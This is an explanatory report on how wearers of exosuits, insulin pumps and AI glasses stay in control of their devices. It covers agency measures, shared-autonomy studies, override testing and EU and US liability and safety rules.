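The device can reasonably refuse a request for more force or a larger dose if it exceeds a limit that the wearer and her clinician agreed on beforehand. Below that limit, the device might warn her, explain why and let her proceed. The limit is hard to set. The participants in the Norwegian study were experienced and well informed, and a limit that suits them could be too high for someone who started on a pump last month. A limit low enough for a beginner would bring back the frustration the participants described, so the clinician should be able to raise it as the wearer gains experience.

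## Measuring whether the wearer is still in control

An override only helps if the wearer notices that something is wrong and can act in time, so an assessor has to test the wearer and her devices together. Asking her whether she feels in control is not enough, because participants in Yan's permission experiment felt highly in control while they let through roughly half of the actions they had not requested.

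Researchers use questionnaires, time-estimation tests and records of behaviour, and the results often disagree.

### What each measure picks up

People can rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm" on a questionnaire, which is inexpensive and can cover one device at a time. But people tend to feel in control when things go well. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with machines, describes an experiment in which the computer did not carry out many of the participants' commands. They still reported more agency with its assistance than without it, because they performed better. Answers may also reflect what participants think the researchers want to hear, as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns.

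Time-estimation tests measure the sense of control indirectly. People tend to perceive a deliberate act and its result as closer together in time than they really were, an effect called intentional binding. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a clock version of the test, in which a hand circles a dial every 2.56 seconds and participants report where it stood when they pressed a key or heard a tone. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials that have only a key press or only a tone. In a quicker version, participants estimate the gap between the key press and the tone in milliseconds.

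*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used the quicker version to study people instructing a computer. Fifty online participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way and won or lost points. In some rounds, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

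Participants underestimated the time between the key press and the voice, but not the time between the voice and the movement. By this measure, they felt they had caused the computer's reply but not the movement that followed. Their time estimates did not differ significantly between rounds in which they chose the direction and rounds in which the computer did. In their ratings, however, they mostly said they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had picked it. The time estimates therefore did not show whether the device did what the wearer chose, which is the difference that matters most to her.

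The test's zero point is also hard to interpret. Didion and colleagues used a regression to adjust the estimates for the length of the gap, then analysed the errors left over. These errors normally average zero across all the data, so if their average is negative for one gap, it has to be positive for the other. The experiment is good evidence that the movement produced less binding than the voice, but weaker evidence that the movement produced none.

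Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested the same people with time estimates, ratings, and a test of whether tones seem quieter to the person who triggers them. The two indirect tests, time estimates and tone loudness, did not correlate with each other or with the ratings. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* notes that the clock version of the time test may be more reliable than direct estimates of the gap, but a more reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Both versions also need a distinct act followed by a distinct event, so they suit a spoken command to the glasses but not an exosuit that pulls at every step.

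Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they correct a device, change its settings or stop it. They can show whether the wearer is actually in control, provided the assessor knows what the wearer was trying to do. But they don't show why people act as they do. A wearer who never overrides her exosuit may be satisfied, unaware of its mistakes or too tired to intervene.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
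|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether she believes she caused and controlled the action | Commands that the device ignored while things went well |
| Time estimation | Possibly, an automatic feeling of having caused an event | Whether the event was the one she chose |
| Corrections, overrides and settings | What she does about a problem | Problems she doesn't notice, and her reasons for doing nothing |
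| Commanded and executed motion | How far the device departed from her command | Whether she welcomed the departure |

### The disagreement angle

The last row of the table can be a single number. The disagreement angle is the angle between the direction the wearer commands and the direction in which the device moves:

θ = arctan2(|output × wearer|, output · wearer)

The first term is the size of the cross product, which grows as the two directions separate. The second is the dot product, which is largest when they point the same way. Arctan2 converts the two terms into an angle from 0° (the device goes where she steers) to 180° (it goes the opposite way).

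In the earlier example, the wearer steers an extra arm forward at 0.1 m/s while the machine steers it left at the same speed. With a blending weight α of 0.3, the arm moves 0.07 m/s forward and 0.03 m/s left. The cross product of the wearer's command and the arm's motion has magnitude 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, and their dot product is 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007, so the angle between them is θ = arctan(0.003 / 0.007) ≈ 23°. With α at 0.6, θ = arctan(0.006 / 0.004) ≈ 56°.

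*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) proposes the angle as a stand-in for part of the sense of agency. The paper draws on a theory that people compare the result they expect from an action with the result they get, and feel less in control when the two differ. A device can calculate the angle many times a second during a task and reduce its help when the angle stays large, whereas the wearer can only answer a questionnaire afterwards.

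The angle has several limitations. It ignores speed, so it would miss the arm in the example slowing from 0.1 to 0.076 m/s. It is undefined when the wearer gives no command. At a single joint that only bends and straightens, it can only be 0° or 180°. Most seriously, it falls to zero if she gives up and steers wherever the machine is going, so a small angle does not by itself show that the machine is following her.

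*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) uses a related measure, disagreement, defined as one minus the average cosine of the angle between the person's command and the robot's own command. In the example, the commands are at right angles, so the cosine is 0 and the disagreement is 1, whatever the value of α. Disagreement measures how much the commands conflict, while Collier's angle measures how much that conflict changes the movement. An assessor could use both, because high disagreement with a small angle means that the movement still follows the wearer's command.

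With several agents, the assessor has to measure the angle between the wearer's original command and the arm's final movement. Suppose the arm runs three programs in sequence, each with a weight of 0.4, and all three command full speed to the left while the wearer steers forward at full speed. The first program turns the command by 34°, the second by another 27° and the third by another 14°. The arm moves 75° away from where the wearer steered, but the supplier of the third program would see a disagreement of only 14° between the command it received and the one it sent. These angles are calculated from the blending rule, not measured in an experiment with several agents.

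### The robot arm with a dial

Collier and colleagues tested how automation affects the sense of agency with 24 people, most of them under 30. Participants used a joystick to steer a table-mounted robot arm, which they did not wear, towards an object. The target was programmed into the machine, which always steered straight for it. The researchers set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling the participants, who then rated four statements about agency on a five-point scale.

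Scores on all four statements fell as α rose. The researchers' tests suggest that scores changed most in the middle of the range and differed little among the lowest weights or among the highest. Participants could usually tell two settings apart if the weights differed by 0.2 or more, but most judged the settings equal when the difference was 0.1.

Agency scores were higher when the arm took a longer, less direct path (r = 0.52). Collier and colleagues interpret this as a possible trade-off between feeling in control and performing well. But the correlation pools 120 ratings from all five weights, and a higher weight means more automation, which straightens the path and lowers the score. The correlation therefore does not show that people who felt more in control did worse at a given weight. In some trials with a high weight, the path was close to the shortest possible and the agency score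 was still above neutral.

In the second part, participants set α themselves with a dial while they grasped a bottle or lifted a golf ball off a tee. Each participant completed eight trials, for a total of 192. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 53.6 percent of trials, around 1 in 20.3 percent and at 0 in 4.7 percent. In two thirds of the trials, participants did not touch the dial after the trial began.

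The dial started every trial at 0.5, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have biased participants toward an even split. Only 15.6 percent of trials included a change during the task that was large enough to notice, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people didn't want to adjust the split. The researchers suspect that using the dial during the task took too much attention. Participants could also set it before they started, so an unchanged dial was sometimes a deliberate choice.

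### The simulated kitchen

Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, appear to have found nearly the opposite. They tested 30 healthy adults in pairs. Each person controlled one robot in a simulated kitchen, and the pair had ten minutes to serve themselves the right food and drink. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and scalp electrodes detected which of two options they chose by imagining a movement.

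At the manual level, participants steered the robot with their eyes and chose each object and action. At the shared level, they looked at a place such as the cupboard and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they chose a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

| | Manual | Shared | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that completed the task | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
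| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Participants generally preferred full automation. They rated it the easiest to use and the least work.

In the paper's results, the average score for feeling in control was highest with shared control and lowest with full automation. The level of automation had a significant overall effect (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between shared control and full automation came closest (p = 0.065). Scores for feeling helpless did not differ significantly either. These results don't support the statement in the paper's introduction that manual control scored significantly worse on agency.

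### What could reconcile the two

Full automation had the lowest average agency score in both studies, so they conflict less on agency than they seem to. The main differences are that manual control did not score highest in the kitchen study and that participants there preferred the option in which they felt least in control.

The quality of the manual controls could explain much of this, because people whose commands often fail have little control to lose. A joystick moves an arm fairly dependably, but the kitchen system interpreted imagined movements correctly only 59 percent of the time in tests on recorded data, when guessing would give 50 percent. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) provides some support for this explanation. Participants followed a moving target with a joystick while a computer supplied part of the control. Their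 sense of agency rose with automation and began to decline only when the computer's share exceeded 90 percent. More help can apparently make people feel more in control while they are still operating something and doing it better.

The two systems also automated different parts of the task. Collier's participants steered continuously. When α was 1, they still had to push the joystick to move the arm, but the direction they pushed had no effect, and they could feel this. Douglas's participants gave one command, the name of a meal, and then waited. If the right meal arrived, the result matched that command.

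Preference also differs from agency, because someone can like automated help without feeling in control. Collier's participants were told that time did not matter, which removed one reason to want automation, while the kitchen task had a time limit. The help's reliability may matter too. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* cites a flight-simulator experiment in which agency fell as automation rose, as it did in Collier's study, and argues from its own results that reliability affects how much control people feel.

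No study here has tested these explanations against each other. An experiment could do so by having the same people operate the same robot with both reliable and unreliable controls, each at several levels of automation. If poor controls explain the kitchen result, manual control should score highest on agency with the reliable controls but not with the unreliable ones.

Neither experiment tested one person with several agents. Douglas's kitchen had two robots, but each participant had their own and borrowed their partner's only briefly, at the manual and shared levels.

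### What disabled users say

In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) worked with ten people who use power wheelchairs and have limited use of their arms. The participants used a robotic arm clamped to a table to pour popcorn kernels into a jug and put on the lid. First they drove the arm near the objects with a joystick and tapped a touchscreen to let software do the fine work. They then repeated the task using only the joystick.

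The task took 940 seconds on average with the joystick alone and 328 with the software, which was the fastest arrangement. The joystick alone also needed 165 mode changes instead of 17, and participants found it more mentally demanding. Seven of the ten still preferred it. The other three preferred a third arrangement, in which they could ask for help at any moment from a researcher who played the part of the software.

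Their reasons were independence and a sense of accomplishment. One explained that although the robot's hand was not their own, "my hand is on the joystick." Several liked automation as a backup for days when they were ill or got stuck. They asked for help when they couldn't see well, were tired, worried about safety or needed more precision. Some wanted only information, such as whether the lid was centred over the jug.

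These participants may value self-reliance more than most, because the researchers recruited them at a sports event for veterans. They also had much better arm function than typical owners of such robots: their median score was 83 out of 128, compared with 5. One participant suggested that a friend with a more severe injury might benefit more from automation. Everyone used the software first, and nobody had more than two hours for the novelty to wear off.

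Longer use does not necessarily change the preference for control. Collier and colleagues summarise an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injury, in which full automation took much less effort but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. They also cite a study of robot-assisted feeding in which people with mobility impairments tended to prefer options that took more effort but gave them more control. The Norwegian pump users also wanted more ways to intervene, although they had chosen to live with an automated device.

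This evidence suggests that designers should not give disabled users more automation just because it saves time, but it doesn't show that all disabled users want manual control. Someone who can't operate a joystick faces a different choice from someone who finds one slow to use. Douglas and colleagues asked their healthy participants what a person with a motor disability would prefer, but those answers are guesses and can't replace asking disabled people.

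### What volunteers say

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 adults under 35, recruited at a university, to imagine four household robots. The participants saw descriptions and a video but did not use a robot. The researchers' statistical model gives these agency scores out of 5:

| Robot | Predicted agency score |
|---|---|
| The user controls it remotely | 3.4 |
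| The user teaches it, and it then acts alone | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it acts alone | 1.5 |
| A hired professional controls it remotely | 1.4 |

Involving another person or company lowered the score more than automation did. This matters for worn devices because the maker usually writes the rules. The woman on the staircase might feel more in control of her hearing aids if she had decided herself when calls take priority. However, the description of the robot that learns from its user also included a controller that let the user take over, and that override may account for part of the robot's advantage.

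Preferences depended on risk. Participants favoured robots that act alone for watering plants or fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves for preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication. A single level of automation is therefore unlikely to suit all of a person's devices.

In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), eighteen volunteers wore two robotic arms on their backs while a hidden operator moved them. In one condition, the arms followed a standard script. In the other, participants wrote their own rules for where and how the arms could move, then tried out and revised those rules.

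With their own rules, participants reported more agency and gave higher ratings for trust (a median of 5.42 against 4.18 out of 7) and safety (3.33 against 3.00 out of 5). Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, also rose less when an arm approached, but did not differ while the arm handed over an object, held something steady or withdrew. The rules varied across the body. Seventeen of the 18 participants wanted the arms to stay about an arm's length from the head, and most let the robotic hand act more freely than the robotic elbow. One participant accepted a close handover because "I'm expecting it and I can stop it."

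Participants found some movements a bit scary but never thought the arms were out of control, and nobody pressed the stop button. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether they could have stopped an arm in time. It also doesn't show how two independent agents would behave, because one human operator controlled the arms. Software might follow the participants' rules less faithfully than a person does.

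A wearer can feel more in control yet be less precise. *MESSPa* (Vimolmongkolporn, Gourmelen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small robotic arm that the wearer can take off the shoulder and operate from a distance. Thirteen volunteers moved it with their shoulder and upper body, while small balloons pressed on the shoulder to show where the arm was. The researchers compared them with 12 people who had used a keyboard in an earlier study.

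With the arm detached, the shoulder group felt more agency and worked faster, but aimed less accurately when pointing was their only task. The errors were only a few millimetres. The experiment can't separate the effect of the body movements from that of the balloons, and the two groups took part in different studies. Tests of wearing the arm for one or two hours a day over several days are still preliminary.

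### A test plan for several agents

None of these studies measured whether one wearer stays in control of several independent agents, so the plan below is a proposal based on tests of single machines. Healthy volunteers can try the equipment first, but the conclusions must rest on tests with people like the intended wearers.

Each person should use each device alone and all of them together, in an order that varies between people. If the woman on the staircase can stop her exosuit in 0.8 seconds when she wears only the suit but needs 1.4 seconds during a phone call, the combination slows her by 0.6 seconds. Averaging the results over all conditions would hide this delay.

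#### Unwanted switches

The devices log every automatic switch. The wearer should mark the ones she didn't want soon after they happen, but not while she is still on the stairs. The assessor also needs to count switches that should have happened and didn't, because otherwise a device that never switches would get a perfect score.

The test should include changes of mind. The guidance-field study had some participants switch goals when they heard a prompt halfway through a task, and others hesitate between goals. The woman could set off for the lift and then hear an instruction to take the stairs. This would show whether the devices adjust to her new goal or keep acting on their first guess.

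A short trial provides little information about rare events. If no unwanted switch occurs in T hours, and such switches happen independently at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour at 95 percent confidence. Three days without an unwanted switch are therefore compatible with a rate of one a day, and 30 such days with a rate of one every ten days.

#### Override success and delay

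Waiting for a wearer to press stop on her own may produce no data, as happened with the two robotic arms, so the assessor has to create faults. While a safety harness supports the wearer, the assessor, without warning, makes the suit pull slightly late, the glasses begin an unwanted purchase or the hearing aids change program. Long stretches without faults keep her from expecting one and let the assessor count accidental stops.

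A stop succeeds only if the right device reaches its safe state in time and the other devices keep doing what the wearer needs. If the wearer stops a purchase, the assessor should also check later that no other agent has completed it.

Suppose every stop works. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

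p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 stops, that gives 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or nearly 10 percent. The last column below is for a wearer who needs to stop the device once a week.

| Stops without a failure | Failure rate still possible | What that rate would mean for her |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | One failure about every 11 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | One about every 20 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | One about every two years |
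| 3,000 | 0.1% | One about every 19 years |

One failure in 300 stops raises the upper limit from 1 to about 1.6 percent. To keep the limit at 1 percent with one failure, the assessor would need about 473 stops.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but ten stops by the same person are not. If a tremor makes her miss the button once, she will probably miss it again. A rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is how similar one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With 30 wearers, ten stops each and a ρ of 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 107 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 2.8 percent. In the extreme case, the override always works for some people and never for others. Even if it works for all 30 wearers, it could then still fail for nearly one person in ten.

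The assessor can test the electronics and the radio link without a wearer, by having a machine press the button 3,000 times on a bench. The assessor needs wearers to test whether people notice the fault, choose the right control and reach it.

Slow responses matter more than the average delay. The simplest method is to set a limit beforehand, such as one second from the start of the wrong pull until the cord goes slack, and count any slower stop as a failure. The same table then covers both success and delay.

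#### Whether she can tell which agent acted

After some events, the assessor asks the wearer whether the cause was the exosuit, the hearing aids, the glasses or the wearer herself. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. With 20 events, nine correct answers are enough to show that she is probably not just guessing, but she would still blame the wrong source more than half the time. A target of 18 out of 20 is more useful for someone who has to choose the right stop control.

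If the wearer often mistakes a late pull for tired legs, the suit needs a clearer signal. Small changes need special attention because most of Collier's participants did not notice a difference of 0.1 in the weight. If several agents each take another tenth, she might lose much of her control without feeling any of the individual changes.

#### Use over weeks

A wearer who wants to do everything herself on the first day may welcome help by the third week, or may have stopped using the device. The devices should record how long she wears them, which settings she changes, how often she overrides them and which functions she turns off. Short interviews can then explain the numbers. For example, an assessor who saw only that a user had disconnected an insulin pump might assume a technical fault, when the user was trying to exercise.

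The effect of default settings needs a separate test. An assessor could start half the wearers with a low level of help and half with a high one, both within safe limits. If the groups gradually converge, their settings probably reflect what people want. If each group stays near its starting point, the settings mostly reflect the default.

The assessor should repeat the override test at the end. After a month without a serious fault, the woman may be slower to notice one, or may have forgotten which button stops the suit.

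## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

The exosuit's legal category determines whether the maker had to give the woman a stop control and who had to check it before sale. In the European Union, the maker largely decides that category by stating what the product is for. A suit for people with weak hips is a medical device because it compensates for an impairment. If the maker sells nearly the same motors and cords to warehouse staff who lift boxes, the suit is a machine. The woman's AI glasses, which handle messages and train tickets, are consumer electronics.

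The table shows the EU rules as of early December 2026.

| | Exosuit for weak hips | Exoskeleton for lifting boxes | AI glasses for errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Medical device | Machine | Consumer product |
| Main safety law | Medical Device Regulation | Machinery Directive; Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 | Radio-equipment and general product-safety rules |
| Who checks it before sale | An independent body, except for most devices in the lowest risk class | Usually the maker; an independent body if self-learning software performs a safety function | Usually the maker |
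| AI Act's rule on human oversight | From 2 August 2028, if an independent body has to be involved | Not directly; similar machinery rules due by 2 August 2028 | Normally none |

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a detailed rule on overriding a machine. The rule covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives its current wording. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and avoid relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

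For the exosuit, this rules out a stop that cuts the power if that would make the wearer fall. But the Article sets no time limit, and the powers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A maker could argue that a three-second stop complies, although the woman would take five or six steps in that time.

It is also unclear whether these powers are hers. The Article gives them to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" and assumes that the system goes to a "deployer". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that this term excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so the woman is not a deployer at home. A hospital that lends out exosuits is one, and could make a physiotherapist the overseer. However, the Act also requires that people can oversee the system effectively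 while it is in use, and on a station staircase only she can do that. A maker should therefore give her the controls, even though the text doesn't plainly say so.

### Which wearables it covers, and from when

A product's AI is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an independent body to assess the product. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed both conditions and postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

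Software used only for convenience, performance or non-safety aspects of user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The glasses' calendar therefore does not count, but the exosuit's stair recognition does, because an error can make the suit pull at full strength while the wearer is going downstairs. The Omnibus also excludes independent assessments that a product needs only because of risks such as radio interference from the test for high-risk status, which keeps many connected gadgets out of the high-risk group.

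If the glasses begin sending the location of stairs to the exosuit, their camera software could endanger the wearer, and it becomes much harder to argue that the software is only a convenience. A maker should therefore review the classification whenever it adds a link to another device.

Software that recognises emotions can also be high-risk, under rules that apply from 2 December 2027. The Act defines it as software that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Taken literally, this definition might include an exosuit that infers from the wearer's gait that she intends to climb. But the examples in the Act's introduction are feelings such as anger and amusement, so lawmakers probably weren't thinking of intentions to move. Glasses that infer whether a friend is annoyed fit the definition much more clearly.

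Article 14, the AI Act's oversight rule, is due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Models already on sale by then are exempt, including new units, until their design changes significantly. A maker that first sells an exosuit model in July 2028 could keep selling it for years without meeting the rule, though medical-device law would still apply.

The Omnibus took machinery out of the part of the Act where Article 14 applies directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The wearer of the warehouse exoskeleton should then have similar protection under that regulation.

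Medical devices may follow the same route. In December 2025, the Commission proposed reducing the regulatory burden on device makers (European Parliament, 2025). According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the proposal would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless a later Commission act applied specific ones. Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest.

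This is not yet law. A progress report by the Council of the EU from the first half of 2026 says that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text. The Medical Device Regulation remains in force, and MedTech Dive reports that some makers have until 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk class. A designer who builds a working stop now will be ready whatever the outcome.

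### How the United States approves parts of an insulin system

The EU rules mostly deal with one product at a time. For automated insulin delivery, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further and created separate classes for the glucose sensor, the pump and the software that chooses the dose. Each class is moderate-risk and has its own requirements. A maker can get one part cleared without submitting a complete system, provided the part meets the requirements for working with other parts.

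| Part | First product | What its maker must show | What happens when communication fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor | Dexcom G6, 2018 | Accurate readings over the sensor's life and secure transmission | Gaps in the data must not stop connected devices from doing their job |
| Pump | Tandem t:slim X2, 2019 | Accurate delivery as temperature and pressure vary, and timely detection of problems such as blockages | Treatment must stay safe during the loss of contact and when contact returns |
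| Dosing controller | Tandem Control-IQ, 2019 | Good clinical results, and a way to ensure that connected sensors and pumps meet its specifications | Treatment must stay safe, and the controller must log critical events |

For sensor readings of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the maker must show with 95 percent confidence that more than 70 percent are within 15 percent of the blood value and more than 99 percent are within 40 percent. For example, if a person's blood glucose is 100 mg/dL, most readings should be between 85 and 115, and almost all between 60 and 140. To rule out dangerous reversals, no blood value in the study may be above 180 when the matching sensor reading is below 70.

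These limits let the controller's maker design for a known amount of sensor error. The maker must specify which sensors and pumps may connect, so the classes do not permit every combination. The classes also do not require a company to connect its pump to a competitor's controller.

The pump must record all drug delivery, commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and the user's responses to them, and lost or restored connections. The record must remain available long enough for the makers of connected devices to investigate a problem together.

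#### A phone app that emptied a pump's battery

In 2024, the FDA announced a recall of version 2.7 of Tandem's iPhone app for the t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system would restart it each time. This increased Bluetooth communication with the pump and drained its battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected. By mid-April 2024, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. Tandem corrected the fault with a new version of the app.

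The app and the pump interfered with each other through the battery, although the dose was calculated correctly. Testing only the dosing commands would not have revealed the problem. One company made both products, so it could trace and correct the fault. If different companies had made them, each might have spent weeks blaming the other.

#### What other wearables could borrow

A similar scheme for exoskeletons might have separate classes for sensors that report terrain, suits that accept those reports, and coordinators. The sensor's maker would have to show how often it mistakes stairs for level ground and how old its reports can be. The suit's maker would have to show that the suit stays safe when a report is wrong, late or missing.

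The rules for glucose controllers on lost connections and shared records transfer more easily than the accuracy limits. A glucose controller exchanges a few well-defined quantities, and sensors like the G6 send a reading every five minutes. But balance depends on many joints at once, and a report that is one second old can already be useless on stairs.

### Standards mostly test what the maker specifies

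Engineers use safety standards to show that they have met broad legal duties. Several standards apply to worn devices, but none of those below would require anyone to test the woman's particular combination if she had assembled it herself.

| Standard | What it covers | Combinations of devices |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal-care robots, including worn robots that are not medical devices | Mainly one robot and its user |
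| IEC 80601-2-78 | Medical robots for rehabilitation or for compensating an impairment | Mainly the robot and the equipment its maker specifies |
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical safety and essential performance of medical equipment | Systems whose maker specifies the combination |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Medical controllers that measure the body and adjust treatment | The parts of one control loop |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Medical equipment with some automation, which the title calls "autonomy" | Guidance, with no pass mark |
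| AAMI/UL 2800-1 | Medical products that work together | Combinations with a defined purpose and interface |

EU law follows the same pattern. The Medical Device Regulation requires a device that its maker intends for use with other equipment to be safe in that combination. A company that sells several medical devices as one system generally has to verify that they are compatible. When the woman buys her devices in three shops, no company has sold them as a system, so nobody has a duty to verify their compatibility.

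The AI Act covers part of the gap. The risk assessment it requires includes foreseeable misuse, which can result from interaction with other AI systems. A maker who knows that many customers wear smart glasses should therefore consider how its product interacts with the glasses. But the assessment covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or information, and the Act doesn't require a test with every brand.

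### Two compliant devices, one fall

Suppose the woman has connected her glasses to her exosuit through a coordinator from a third company. Her mandate allows the glasses to report what is ahead but not to command the suit. The suit lets a recent camera report outweigh its own thigh sensors.

She reaches a landing between two flights of stairs, and the camera detects level ground. Every device meets its specification. The glasses have 0.6 seconds to recognise the ground and send the report, the coordinator has 0.3 seconds to pass it on, and the suit may rely on it for one second after it arrives.

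| Event | Time since the camera saw the landing |
|---|---|
| Glasses send "level ground" | 0.6 s |
| Report reaches the suit | 0.9 s |
| Suit stops relying on the report | 1.9 s |

At 110 steps a minute, 1.9 seconds is about three and a half steps. She crosses the landing in two steps, starts down the next flight while the suit is still applying its pull for level ground, and falls.

The exosuit's maker has the most to explain, because it let an outside report outweigh the suit's own sensors and counted the report's age from when it arrived, not from when the camera recorded the ground. Counted from the recording, the report would have been usable for only a tenth of a second after it arrived, which suggests that the link was never fast enough for stairs.

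The glasses' maker can answer that its report was true when the camera took the image. That is a good defence if the report included the image's timestamp and the maker had not advertised the link for use on stairs. Without a timestamp, the suit could not have calculated how old the report was.

The coordinator's supplier was in the best position to add up the delays, because its software communicated with both devices. The supplier would argue in its defence that it promised only to deliver messages within 0.3 seconds. That argument is weaker if it marketed the coordinator as a way to make walking safer.

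The physiotherapist had raised the suit's maximum pull the week before. A court would usually ask whether a competent physiotherapist would have tested the new setting on stairs with the glasses connected, and would check the suit's instructions for guidance on this. If the instructions didn't cover connected devices, the maker bears more of the blame.

The woman was holding her phone instead of the handrail. If the suit's instructions warned her to use the rail, a court might reduce her compensation. But makers know that people answer their phones on stairs, so her lapse doesn't excuse a design that becomes dangerous when they do.

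#### What she would have to prove

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, so the coordinator's supplier can be liable as well as the two device makers. A product that meets every safety rule can still be defective, because the court considers how safe people are entitled to expect it to be, taking into account the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

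The woman normally has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she has shown that it is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the whole amount from one of them, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves. These rules don't cover the physiotherapist, whose liability for negligence depends on national law.

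Products put on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such rules on disclosure and presumptions. If her suit went on the market in November 2026 and the coordinator in January 2027, the old directive would cover the suit and the new one the coordinator, even for the same fall. A substantial modification of the suit after the deadline, including one made by a software update, could bring the suit under the new directive.

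The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply components or services for it, covering the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. This helps if the exosuit's maker built the glasses' software into the suit. If the wearer connected the two devices herself, the companies may have no contract with each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same gap between organisations whose software agents interact, where some failures are beyond any single organisation's controls.

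### The log entries that could settle it

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it lists minimum entries only for certain biometric identification systems. The FDA's list for pumps is a better starting point. For the fall on the stairs, an investigator would need these entries:

| Entry | Kept by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clock corrections | Every device | In what order did things happen? |
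| Thigh angles, estimated walking mode and its probability | Exosuit | Did the suit's own sensors detect the descent? |
| Commanded pull, measured pull and active limits | Exosuit | Did the motor do what the software told it to? |
| Time of the image, terrain label and confidence | Glasses | Was the report right when the camera took the image? |
| Each message received, sent, delayed or blocked, and the rule applied | Coordinator | Where did the delay arise? |
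| Lost and restored connections | Every device | Was a message missing or late? |
| Stop commands and each device's acknowledgement | Every device | Did she try to stop the suit, and did it respond? |
| Calls, warnings and announcements | Hearing aids and glasses | What was competing for her attention? |
| Software versions, settings and who changed them | Every device | What had changed since the last safe descent? |
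| Permissions in force | Coordinator | Had she allowed this link? |

If two clocks differ by half a second, the logs can't show whether the camera report reached the suit before or after the wrong pull began. Keeping the clocks within about 0.05 seconds of each other would be enough here, because the shortest delay in the chain is 0.3 seconds.

An investigator can then run the recorded thigh angles through the suit's software again without the camera report. If the pull drops in time, the report contributed to the wrong pull. A second run with the old maximum shows how much the physiotherapist's change added. Neither run can prove that the woman would have stayed upright, because she would have moved differently with a different pull.

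Detailed logs also reveal how she walks and whom she calls. A reasonable compromise is for the suit to continually overwrite its detailed data, saving the last two minutes only after a fall or a stop. Two minutes of ten signals, each recorded 100 times a second at two bytes per reading, take up only 240 kilobytes. The call log must include the times of calls but can omit their content.

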